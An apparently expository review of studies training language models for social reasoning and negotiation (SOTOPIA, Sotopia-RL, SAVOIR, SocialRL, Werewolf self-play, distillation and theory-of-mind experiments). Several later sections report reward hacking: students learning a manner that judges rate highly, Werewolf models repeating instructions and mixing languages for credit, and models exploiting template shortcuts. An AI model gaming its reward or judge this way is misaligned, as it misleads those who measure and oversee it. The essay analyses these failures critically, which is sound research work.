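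This differs from the SOTOPIA experiments in two ways. First, the student's own base model writes the conversations, so the student can't gain by copying a larger teacher's knowledge, and the answer key is the only outside source of information. Second, the key determines which turn is better, so a firm and well-organised argument for a wrong answer counts against the model, whereas Ma and colleagues' GPT-4o judge could rate a turn higher because it improved the relationship.

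Ni and colleagues compared their main result with different baselines in the two versions of their work, the later of which appeared at NeurIPS.

| | April 2025 version | NeurIPS 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five, in mathematics, science and general exam questions, and social reasoning | Six, in coding, mathematics, science questions and social reasoning |
| Models | Llama-3.1, including the 8B and 70B sizes | Llama-3.1, Ministral and Qwen-2.5 |
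| Largest gain | 29.4% | 16.7 percentage points |
| Baseline | A single agent that reasons step by step | The same base model, finetuned to reason step by step |

The NeurIPS comparison is stricter because both the single agent and the pair have been trained. Suppose a single agent scores 50% before finetuning and 60% afterwards, and a pair trained to collaborate scores 65%. The pair scores 15 points higher than the untrained agent, but 10 of those points could have come from practice on similar problems, so only the remaining 5 are evidence that collaboration helps.

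The two headline figures don't measure how much of the gain came from such practice, because the later version adds coding tasks and a wider set of models. Each figure is also the largest gain in its version, and it is unclear from the April version's abstract whether 29.4% means percentage points or a relative improvement. The 47.8% improvement in the news summary, for Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM, is larger than the maximum that Meta reported. It must come from some other comparison or be a mistake, so it is best left out of the evidence.

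Ni and colleagues report in the NeurIPS version that, without special training, the models' social behaviour was so unhelpful that pairs failed on problems each model could solve alone. This supports the view that conversational habits are part of the skill, since the models had the knowledge they needed but failed when they discussed the problems.

It also suggests a less impressive explanation for the gain, that training only stopped the conversation from doing harm. But a single agent has no partner to mislead it, so if the pair beats a finetuned single agent by up to 16.7 points, training must have done more than remove that harm, at least on that task.

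The extra gain may still not come from disagreement. Two agents talking over several turns write more than one agent does, and language models often do better when they can make several attempts. A fairer test of collaboration would let the single agent write as much text as the pair, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote.

The training had mixed results on other tasks. According to the news summary, the trained models improved on GPQA and HiToM, which the training data didn't cover, so they had learned something that carries over. But both are similar to tasks that the data did cover. In the April version, the collaborative models did worse on MATH than models finetuned to reason alone. The later version seems to have reversed this, since the NeurIPS abstract reports that collaborative training consistently beat the finetuned baseline.

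Human evaluators found that the trained models disagreed more effectively and conversed more naturally. These judgements are about behaviour, so they would fit either a model that had learned when to object or one that had learned to object convincingly.

### Dialogue before reinforcement learning

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a single model. They draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and propose that models reason better when they simulate a discussion among several perspectives.

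Their main experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 give 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 3,600 dialogues in which two, three or four characters with different personalities solve a puzzle together. The researchers sampled 500 of the dialogues with correct solutions for training and another 100 for validation. They finetuned Qwen-2.5-3B to write out the whole discussion, including the character descriptions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning for 250 steps.

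The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{correct format},$$

where both terms are 0 or 1. Nothing in it refers to conversation.

For comparison, another copy of the model was first trained on monologues, in which a single voice solved the same 600 problems correctly. A third copy went straight to reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue-trained model solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue-trained model 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 11% versus 5% at step 70, and 40% versus about 18% at step 150.

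The gain was measured on checked answers, and the monologue control rules out some simple explanations for it. The finetuning data for both groups used the same problems and the same teacher, and included only correct solutions.

However, the monologues may have left out failed attempts as well as conversation. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the dialogue's characters try a combination, notice that it falls short of 32 and start again, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it. If the rest of the data is similar, the dialogue-trained model had more examples of recovering from a failed attempt. Training on monologues with the same false starts would show whether having several speakers adds anything.

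The experiment also lacks a group trained on dialogues that end in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from conversational structure and not from the correctness of the examples, but their design holds correctness constant, so it can't show how much correctness matters.

Dialogue training seems to have given the model a head start more than a new ability. The Qwen model without finetuning reached about 58% by step 250 and eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one. According to the main text, dialogue-trained models end up more accurate than monologue-trained ones, but according to the caption to the learning curves, the two eventually converge as well.

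As the untreated model caught up, it began to ask and answer its own questions and to contradict itself more often, although it wasn't directly rewarded for these habits. This is some of the better evidence that they help with the task, but it isn't proof, because reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits that merely accompany success. The model changed perspective less often after about step 160, when it could find answers with fewer such changes.

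Kim and colleagues also tried the dialogue-trained model on a different task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones, and it again learned faster than the untreated model. That comparison had no monologue group, so finetuning of any kind might have produced the advantage.

To test more directly whether conversational habits cause right answers, the researchers changed a model's internal activity while it solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, was a student finetuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into interpretable features, they found a feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" Strengthening this feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%.

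Strengthening the feature also made the model question itself, change perspective and check its results more often. Conversational features chosen at random helped far less, beating random non-conversational ones by about 4 percentage points. So the large gain comes mostly from this one feature rather than from being conversational in general.

The results of weakening the feature are harder to reconcile with the theory. Weakening it removed about as many changes of perspective and conflicts as strengthening it had added. Conflicts per solution, adjusted for length, fell by 1.35, after rising by 1.06 with strengthening. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, to 23.8%, while strengthening had raised it by 27.7 points. If conflict itself produced right answers, we would expect a bigger loss. Strengthening raised checks against the target by 5.8 and weakening lowered them by 2.3, so checking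 may explain more of the gain than conflict between perspectives does.

### Learned procedure and learned facts

Two papers from October 2026 help explain what a student can learn from worked examples. They concern reasoning, mostly in mathematics and artificial puzzles, and neither involves social dialogue or a partner.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, include the wrong-answer control that Kim and colleagues' experiment lacks. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. A program marked 22,222 solutions as correct and 25,778 as wrong. They then finetuned two copies of each of several models, one on the correct solutions and one on the wrong ones.

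On five maths benchmarks, the students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. This figure could look high just because the models were already good, so Yu and colleagues also calculated how much of the improvement remained:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{correct}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}} = 94.7\%$$

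The pattern was similar outside mathematics. These are average scores on MMLU-Pro, the hardest part of GPQA and a set of programming problems, after training with the ordinary SFT loss:

| Student | Before finetuning | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
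| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

The students didn't memorise the wrong answers either. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the training problems and found that its accuracy rose by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions and by 23.3 points after training on correct ones.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base trained only on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and it improved on the benchmarks almost as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. The variety of problems didn't matter much either, since training on 500 problems with 128 sampled solutions each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four each.

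Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn procedures, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply them to their existing knowledge. Yang and colleagues had found something similar with only ten wrong solutions, and Yu and colleagues' experiments extend the finding to much more data and several model families.

However, one arithmetic slip can spoil an otherwise sound solution, so a wrong final answer doesn't mean that the procedure was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that students can learn from examples of a good procedure even when those examples contain errors, but not that they could learn from examples that only sound like good reasoning.

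Part of the improvement may also come from learning how to present an answer. Before finetuning, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% on GPQA, where guessing would give about 25% because each question has four options. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give its answer in a form that the test accepts. Better presentation can't account for all of the improvement, since the same model also went from 19.8% to 28.8% on programming problems after training on wrong maths solutions, and it is hard to write a correct program by guessing.

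In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from procedure by inventing both. Each fact is a table of 100 entries that maps each pair of digits to a random digit, so a model has to memorise the entries. The procedure is a sequence of seven table look-ups, arranged either as a chain, in which each step uses the previous result, or as a branching tree, in which the model has to hold one result while it works out another.

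The researchers first taught a student 20 tables and how to solve chains. The student could do almost nothing with trees or with five held-out tables. They made three teachers from this student: one that learned the five held-out tables, one that learned to solve trees, and one that learned both. An unchanged copy of the student served as a control teacher.

Tang and Yang then trained the student by on-policy distillation, the method that Gong and colleagues tried on SOTOPIA. They repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

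Students trained with the teacher that could solve trees solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in training, compared with 0.72% for students trained with the control teacher. This is a skill by the definition used so far, because the right answer depends on the digits, the tables and the shape of the tree, and the students' answers changed with them.

Facts carried over much less well. Students of the teacher that had learned the five new tables answered 13.1% of single look-ups correctly, compared with 0.03% for the control. They answered only 0.54% of chains made up of new tables correctly.

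The difference depends on the loss. Tang and Yang's standard method minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's probabilities $P_\theta$ and the teacher's $P_T$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_v P_\theta(v)\log\frac{P_\theta(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. The forward version swaps $P_\theta$ and $P_T$. When the researchers switched to it, the students learned many more of the new facts.

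The gradients suggest why. Let $z_v$ be the raw score from which the student calculates the probability of token $v$. Then

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v} = P_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(v)}{P_T(v)} - D_{\text{reverse}}\right], \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v} = P_\theta(v) - P_T(v).$$

Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of almost 1, but the student gives it 0.001 and puts the rest on a wrong digit, to which the teacher gives one in a million. The forward gradient for the right digit is about −1, while the reverse gradient is about −0.02, nearly 50 times weaker. The reverse loss does little to raise the probability of an answer when the student gives it almost none. It works better when the student already gives the right next step some probability, as may be the case when it has learned every table and only has to learn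 the order of the look-ups.

Ordinary SFT uses the forward kind of gradient, with the teacher's actual token as the target, so Tang and Yang's result is no reason to think that SFT on synthetic dialogues can't teach facts. The result does show that a higher score can come from better use of existing knowledge. With their standard method, real models improved by 6.47 points on competition mathematics but didn't improve at recalling recent facts.

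Bargaining may resemble the tree problems more than the new tables, because the facts that matter, such as the buyer's limit and the seller's last offer, are often in the conversation and the student has to combine them. But unlike a look-up table, a bargaining partner can bluff or change their mind, and nobody has shown that the result extends to such partners.

### Whether the habit appears when it is needed

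Agreement correctness, accuracy on Countdown and the scores in the two distillation papers support the claim that a learned way of proceeding can raise ability, because they all depend on checked answers. Persuasiveness, assertiveness, the evaluators' opinions of the conversations and how often a model questions itself are measures of behaviour, so they support the claim only if the behaviour comes at the right moments.

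Kim and colleagues found that, across 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1 questioned itself, changed perspective and contradicted itself more often on the harder ones, whether they measured difficulty by a judge's rating or by how many other models failed. If these habits were mere mannerisms, they would appear just as often on easy problems. This evidence is about a model trained with reinforcement learning, however, not about students finetuned on its text. Hu, Peng and colleagues found that such students adjust the length of their reasoning to the problem less well than DeepSeek-R1 does.

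*CRAwDAD* (2025) offers another test, in which Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions of cause and effect. When the models disagreed at first, discussion turned wrong answers into right ones much more often than the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 conceded more readily and also improved more.

DeepSeek-R1 could have made that gain by accepting Qwen3's answers without weighing the arguments, because Qwen3 was the more accurate model to begin with. But Qwen3 also improved, correcting many of its mistakes after talking to a weaker partner while usually defending the answers it had right. Uniform deference to that partner would have lowered its score, so Qwen3 must have been somewhat selective. The researchers hadn't trained either model for debate, so the result shows that this kind of selectivity is possible but doesn't show that synthetic dialogues teach it.

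Other researchers do train models for debate. In *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard debate between models as a promising way to improve the models' answers. They point out that reinforcement learning usually has models solve problems alone, which doesn't prepare them to use the different arguments that come up in a debate. Their method uses reinforcement learning to prepare a single model for debate.

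Knowing when to hedge is especially hard to learn from someone else's conversations. A teacher's dialogues contain hedges where the teacher is uncertain, or where its style calls for them, but the student will be uncertain about different things. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) make this point about supervised finetuning in general, since the examples would have to reflect the particular student's knowledge. They instead reward a group of collaborating agents collectively for reaching correct answers, which encourages each agent to learn when to rely on its memory, use a tool or express uncertainty.

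## The view that the training signal decides which of the two is learned

On a third view, the problem arises because SFT copies the teacher's compliments along with its well-timed offers, so whether a student learns style or skill depends on which conversations or individual turns its developers select and reward.

The training updates show why. Let $h_t$ be everything the student can see before turn $t$, and $y_t$ what it then writes. Reinforcement learning moves the parameters roughly in the direction

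$$\sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the turn, usually measured against an average. SFT follows the same formula with the teacher's turns and $r_t = 1$ for all of them. Suppose now that a judge sets the reward and that $r_t = k_t + b\,m_t$, where $k_t$ is how much the turn helps to reach the goal, $m_t$ is how much the judge likes its manner, and $b$ is the weight the judge gives to manner. One part of the update then strengthens useful moves, and the other strengthens the manner whether or not it helped. A better training signal would have a smaller $b$.

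Four recent methods try to improve the training signal on SOTOPIA. *Sotopia-RL* uses a language model to divide a conversation's rating among its utterances. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates each utterance's share from simulated continuations. *SocialRL*, from September 2026, rewards six qualities of each turn in addition to the result. In *One Model, All Roles*, from February 2026, a single model plays every participant and receives a reward only at the end. For all four methods, a language model judges success on SOTOPIA.

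| Method | Scores in training come from | Test scores come from | Test partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sotopia-RL* | GPT-4o, through a 7B model trained to predict its scores | GPT-4o, four other models, human raters | GPT-4o, the student after SFT only, and three others |
| SAVOIR | A SOTOPIA judge, through a similar predictor | GPT-4o | Itself, GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two Gemini models |
| *SocialRL* | Qwen3.5-35B for turns, DeepSeek-v4-flash for results | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-35B, GPT-5.5 |
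| *One Model, All Roles* | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat | The untrained Qwen2.5-7B |

### Dividing a rating among utterances

For *Sotopia-RL*, GPT-4o read finished conversations between two copies of itself and scored how much each utterance had contributed to the speaker's goal. The reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t,$$

where $G$ is the goal rating for the whole conversation and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the utterance's contribution. In a conversation rated 9, a decisive offer with $A_t = 1$ gets the full 9 and an irrelevant remark gets nothing. The researchers did the same for the relationship and knowledge ratings, rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them.

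These scores use hindsight, which the student doesn't have during a conversation. The researchers therefore trained a second model, also Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the reward from the conversation so far. They trained the student with SFT on GPT-4o's conversations, then had it write 16 versions of each reply and reinforced the versions with higher predicted rewards.

The way credit was divided among utterances made a large difference. With the student's SFT version as the partner, SFT alone gave a goal rating of 6.76 on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, and the full method gave 7.81. The rating was 6.69 when GPT-4o scored each utterance without seeing what came after it, and 5.61, well below SFT alone, when every utterance got the same reward for the goal. This supports the view that the signal matters, because the student was the same each time.

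However, one of GPT-4o's instructions could favour an agreeable style, because it defines effective utterances as those that draw a positive response from the other speaker. A buyer who offers far too much will get a positive response, so only the overall rating $G$ counts against the offer.

Feng and colleagues object that GPT-4o has no principled way to divide the credit and looks only at what happened, while a good utterance may open up possibilities that the conversation never reached. They take a subset $S$ of a speaker's utterances, rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the replies to them, and have two models finish it twice. The average of the judge's ratings is the subset's value, $v(S)$. Each utterance's reward is then its Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games:

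$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ utterances by the speaker. The formula averages what utterance $i$ adds over every order in which the utterances could join the conversation. In an example with three utterances, the second adds 1.2 if it joins first (two of the six orders), 0.8 after only the first utterance (one order), 1.0 after only the third (one order), and 0.6 after both (two orders). Its Shapley value is therefore 0.9. Since each additional utterance doubles the number of subsets, Feng and colleagues estimate the values from at most 200 subsets.

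In another example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia's statement that she needs to win gets a value of 0.4, her promise to help afterwards 0.8, her specific offer to stop in five minutes and then write an outline 1.5, and her cheerful closing line 0.3. The four values add up to the difference between the judge's ratings with all her utterances (8.0) and with none (5.0). After rescaling, the offer gets 10 and the closing line 0, which is what someone trying to teach bargaining would want.

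The method can't correct the judge's preferences, though. Shapley values are additive, so if $v = v_{\text{goal}} + b\,v_{\text{manner}}$, then $\phi_i = \phi_i^{\text{goal}} + b\,\phi_i^{\text{manner}}$, with the same $b$ as before. The method therefore credits the right utterances only to the extent that the judge rates goal achievement rather than manner.

### What changes when the reward changes

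*SocialRL* has the best evidence that students learn what the reward covers. After each turn, Qwen3.5-35B writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities: progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, handling of the partner's feelings, consistency with the character, coherence, and the general quality of the turn. The share of criteria that the turn passes is its score $r_{t,i}$ for quality $i$. The reward is

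$$R_t = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\,r_{t,i} \;+\; \mathbf{1}[t = T]\,R_{\text{outcome}},$$

where $T$ is the last turn. The weights $w_{t,i}$ favour rapport early in the conversation, the goal in the middle, and a balance of the two at the end. A further network predicts the rewards still to come, so that an early turn can get credit for a late agreement.

The researchers removed parts of this reward and retrained Qwen2.5-7B each time. These are results with GPT-5.5 as the partner:

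| Training | Goals reached | Change in relationship (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's conversations | 57.9% | 0.437 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| All but progress towards the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| All but the partner's feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |

Removing the reward for progress mainly reduced the number of goals the student reached, while removing the reward for handling feelings mainly reduced its rapport. This pattern would be unlikely if the student had learned one general manner. Training with the outcome reward alone was barely better than no training, so most of the gain came from a model's ratings of single turns.

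The judge in these tests is stricter than SOTOPIA's usual one. It counts a goal as reached only if it can quote the partner's clear agreement, so a polite "that sounds nice" counts as failure. Across 100 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.93 with the average score from three human annotators.

Even so, a success may depend on who spoke first. In one case the researchers describe, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin sets himself a one-minute limit, Ethan agrees, and the judge gives Ethan 0. When the trained model plays Ethan, Benjamin invites the others to call a timer if he stalls, Ethan proposes one for his next turn, and the judge gives Ethan 1. The game speeds up in both conversations. The trained model takes more initiative, but Benjamin has just suggested the solution.

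In *Sotopia-RL*, the dimensions are harder to separate. On the hard scenarios, a student rewarded only for the relationship reached a goal rating of 7.24, and one rewarded only for its goal reached 7.21. Over all 90 scenarios, the figures were 8.33 and 8.11. Friendliness may help people reach agreement, and the researchers suggest it improves the flow of the conversation. But the same numbers would appear if GPT-4o gave higher goal ratings to warm speakers.

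Two dimensions that were not part of the reward also changed. Over all 90 scenarios, the average rating for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.61 with the full method, on a scale whose lowest score is −10. The average rating for material gains rose from 0.57 to 0.93. This rise is harder to explain by warmth, since giving way usually costs money, but GPT-4o also rated this dimension.

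### New partners and new judges

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Sotopia-RL* says that its student doesn't do this, because the student's gains aren't confined to one partner or one judge and also appear in human ratings.

They also argue that the student did more than copy GPT-4o, since a copy could at best have equalled its teacher. With GPT-4o as the partner, the student scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the student trained on GPT-4o's scores and GPT-4o was also the judge. The student could therefore have passed its teacher by learning what GPT-4o scores highly.

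The other judges are better evidence. All five scored the student higher than its SFT version, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but the student may still have learned a manner that language models in general rate highly. Its utterances were about twice as long (76.5 words compared with 37.2), and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns, close to SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20. The researchers present this as richer engagement, but it could equally be a habit that every judge rates highly.

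The gain over SFT was 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o, 0.99 with the SFT model, 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the student had become a better negotiator in general, we would expect the gains to be more even.

The improvement was about half as large in human ratings as in GPT-4o's. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which conversation, rated 28 conversations per method. They gave the student 5.89 and a model trained with the SOTOPIA-π method 5.41, a difference of 0.48, compared with 0.97 in GPT-4o's ratings. Wang and colleagues had already found such a gap between human and model ratings with SOTOPIA-π itself. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 but the annotators' by only 0.09. With so few conversations and no error estimates, these figures are rough.

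Feng and colleagues report a score of 7.18 for SAVOIR on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, and 6.68 for their own re-run of *Sotopia-RL*. The original *Sotopia-RL* paper reports 7.17, which would leave SAVOIR ahead by only 0.01. In self-play over all 90 scenarios, Feng and colleagues list SAVOIR at 8.43 and Sotopia-RL at 7.80. However, *Sotopia-RL* gives 7.80 as the score of its student after SFT alone, and 8.57 for the finished student with the SFT model as its partner. It is therefore unclear whether Shapley values improved the result.

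The comparison within their own experiments is more informative. The score was 6.89 with simulated continuations alone, 6.96 with Shapley values alone, and 7.18 with both. Five human experts also rated the finished model's replies as more strategic than the re-run's (4.06 against 3.41 out of 5). With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, the lead shrank to 0.10 (6.64 against 6.54). The model's score was 10.7% lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Claude, and 17.8% lower with Gemini 3 Pro.

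Feng and colleagues also tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and concluded from their low scores that social intelligence differs in kind from analytical reasoning. In self-play on the hard scenarios, these models scored 5.14 to 5.86, below the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 6.21. But with GPT-4o as the partner, all five scored higher than the untrained Qwen, at 6.19 to 6.70 against 5.90. Two firm negotiators may get less from each other than two compliant ones, so the self-play scores may be a poor measure of either's ability.

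*SocialRL* raised the average score over four partners for all four models it trained. Qwen2.5-7B went from 42.3% to 52.3% of goals, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went from 30.5% to 52.3%. But on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios with GPT-5.5, the strongest partner, two of the four models got worse, with Qwen3-8B falling from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma from 7.05 to 6.22. Before training, Gemma scored about as well there as GPT-5.5 did in the same role (6.95), so a high rating with this partner can't require much bargaining skill.

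### Self-play and a game with a winner

*One Model, All Roles* uses no teacher after an initial round of SFT. The student plays both speakers, GPT-5 rates them, and each speaker's total rating becomes its reward. Because a higher score for one speaker often means a lower score for the other, average scores in self-play can't keep rising. The researchers therefore tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the untrained one.

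It did better than both the untrained model and the *Sotopia-RL* student in the same test. The advantage was larger on five behaviours that weren't part of the reward, especially seeking compromise. The researchers call this emergent social intelligence, but they also point out that the judge gives partial credit for middle ground, so the reward may have taught the model to compromise whether or not a better deal was available.

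Their second experiment uses the game Werewolf, which needs no judge to decide who succeeded. A few players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. Qwen3-4B played all the roles, and players on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they had been voted out early. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. If the test consisted of 100 games, as the earlier test consisted of 100 conversations, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points.

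This outcome is checked, and it is the best sign in these four papers that training improved more than a rating. It still depends on who the model plays against, because a werewolf that confidently claims to be a villager in every game could do well against gullible opponents.

The researchers also found that surviving werewolves hid their identity more often than eliminated ones (59% vs. 35%) and manipulated more votes (43% vs. 26%). They see this as evidence that social intelligence helps players win, but players who survive longer also have more chances to do these things.

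Reward hacking was worse here than on SOTOPIA. One team always wins, so bad turns by the winners got credit too, and the models repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages. To prevent this, the researchers started from games played by human experts, stopped training early, and had GPT-5 cancel the reward for any turn that seemed unnatural or badly formatted. Training failed without these measures, so the researchers needed a model's opinion of how the players talked even though the game had an objective winner.

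### Correct answers that don't carry over

The main objection to the third view comes from an experiment that rewarded only answers a program can check and still didn't produce a general skill. Rewarding only such answers, as the method PaCPO does, is an obvious remedy if judges are the weak point. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about what people know and believe, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. The title of the published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), is a question instead of a claim.

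The model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. The questions came from three collections. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss information. HiToM has stories built from templates, with questions such as where one character thinks another believes an object is. ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult. Sarangi and Salam used 900 training questions from each collection and trained seven models, one for each combination of collections. They used a fourth collection, OpenToM, only for testing, along with FANToM questions that ask for a list of people instead of a choice between two answers.

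| Trained on | FANToM | HiToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason) | 27.0% | 44.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| FANToM | 91.5% | 41.7% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| HiToM | 18.5% | 82.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploreToM | 14.5% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| All three | 92.0% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Each model improved greatly on the kind of question it had practised and hardly at all on anything else. All seven scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. With about 600 test questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so none of these scores differs clearly from the untrained model's 59.2%. The list questions use the same conversations as the ordinary FANToM questions, yet training on FANToM didn't help with them. A model that had learned to track who knows what should have been able to use that knowledge in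 either format.

The HiToM results suggest what the model learned instead. HiToM's questions range from first order, about one character's belief, to fourth order, about a belief about a belief about a belief about a belief. Before training, the model got 65.8% of the first-order questions right and 34.2% of the fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on the first order and 94.2% on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. A model trained only on the fourth order scored 85.8% on that order but fell to 35.0% on the first.

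Reasoning about beliefs should get harder as the beliefs become more nested. Sarangi and Salam therefore think the model learned some regularity in the templates that reveals the answer, most reliably in the complicated stories, but they don't identify it. The model may also have used another shortcut. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often pick the most likely of the listed answers instead of working the answer out, and HiToM questions list 15 options.

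In the earlier notation, the reward here had almost no $b$, since only the 0.1 for format depended on presentation. The reward still couldn't distinguish reasoning from a shortcut that gives the same answers on the training questions. A good signal can keep the judge's taste out of training, but the training cases also have to vary enough for shortcuts to fail, and three collections at once evidently didn't vary enough.

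The experiment tested one 7B model, using questions about finished stories and conversations instead of a live partner. Its results also differ from those of Ni and colleagues, whose models reportedly improved on HiToM without training on it. In this experiment, training on ExploreToM lowered the HiToM score from 44.4% to 37.1%. Ni and colleagues' models trained on whole discussions and may have learned something more general from them, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

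### Closeness to the teacher's choices

An earlier study, *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency* (Lore, Ilami and Heydari, 2024), seemed to show that a small model can easily learn social reasoning from a large one. The researchers gave a large model 20 scenarios that place strategic games in different social settings, then finetuned a smaller model on its responses. The small model's choices became closer to the large model's, which the researchers presented as a transfer of theory of mind. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* still cites the study among promising results.

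Scoring a student model by how closely it matches its teacher can't separate imitation from skill, because a perfect imitator would get full marks. Suppose the teacher, a large model, cooperates whenever the other player is a friend. A student that has learned to react to the word "friend" will match the teacher just as well as one that takes both the payoffs and the friendship into account. A student that avoids a teacher's mistake and plays better will lose points for it.

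How little the measure reveals is easy to calculate. Take games with two options, one of which is better given the player's goal. Let the teacher choose the better option in a share $p$ of the games, and let the student agree with the teacher in a share $q$. If $p + q \ge 1$, the student's own share of better choices can be anything in the range

$$p + q - 1 \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|.$$

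If the teacher is right in 70% of games and the student agrees with it in 80%, the student could be right in anywhere from 50% to 90%. It might have copied all of the teacher's mistakes or corrected two thirds of them. Testing on new games doesn't solve the problem if the score is still agreement with the teacher, because a habit of cooperating with friends carries over to new games as easily as an understanding of the games does.

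## Whether judges and human raters can tell style from skill

The three views disagree first about what a higher rating means. If students mainly learn style, a judge's ratings should rise more than the conversations improve. If conversational habits are part of the skill, ratings from both judges and people should reflect a real improvement. On the third view, the meaning of a higher rating depends largely on whether the judge that chose the training data also gives the test score. SOTOPIA-π is a good place to start because both GPT-4 and people rated its students.

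### How much of the gain people confirmed

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in two stages. In the first, behaviour cloning, they used SFT to train it on conversations between two copies of GPT-4. For each task and character, they kept the two conversations with the highest goal ratings from GPT-4, plus any others in which both speakers passed a threshold based on the average ratings. In the second, self-reinforcement, two copies of Mistral-7B talked to each other, GPT-4 rated the conversations, and they trained Mistral-7B on the top 20% for each task.

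The researchers then had each model talk to GPT-3.5-turbo in SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, twice per scenario. Two people rated each of these 28 conversations without knowing which model played which character. These are the goal ratings, with the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ones:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before finetuning | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
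| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

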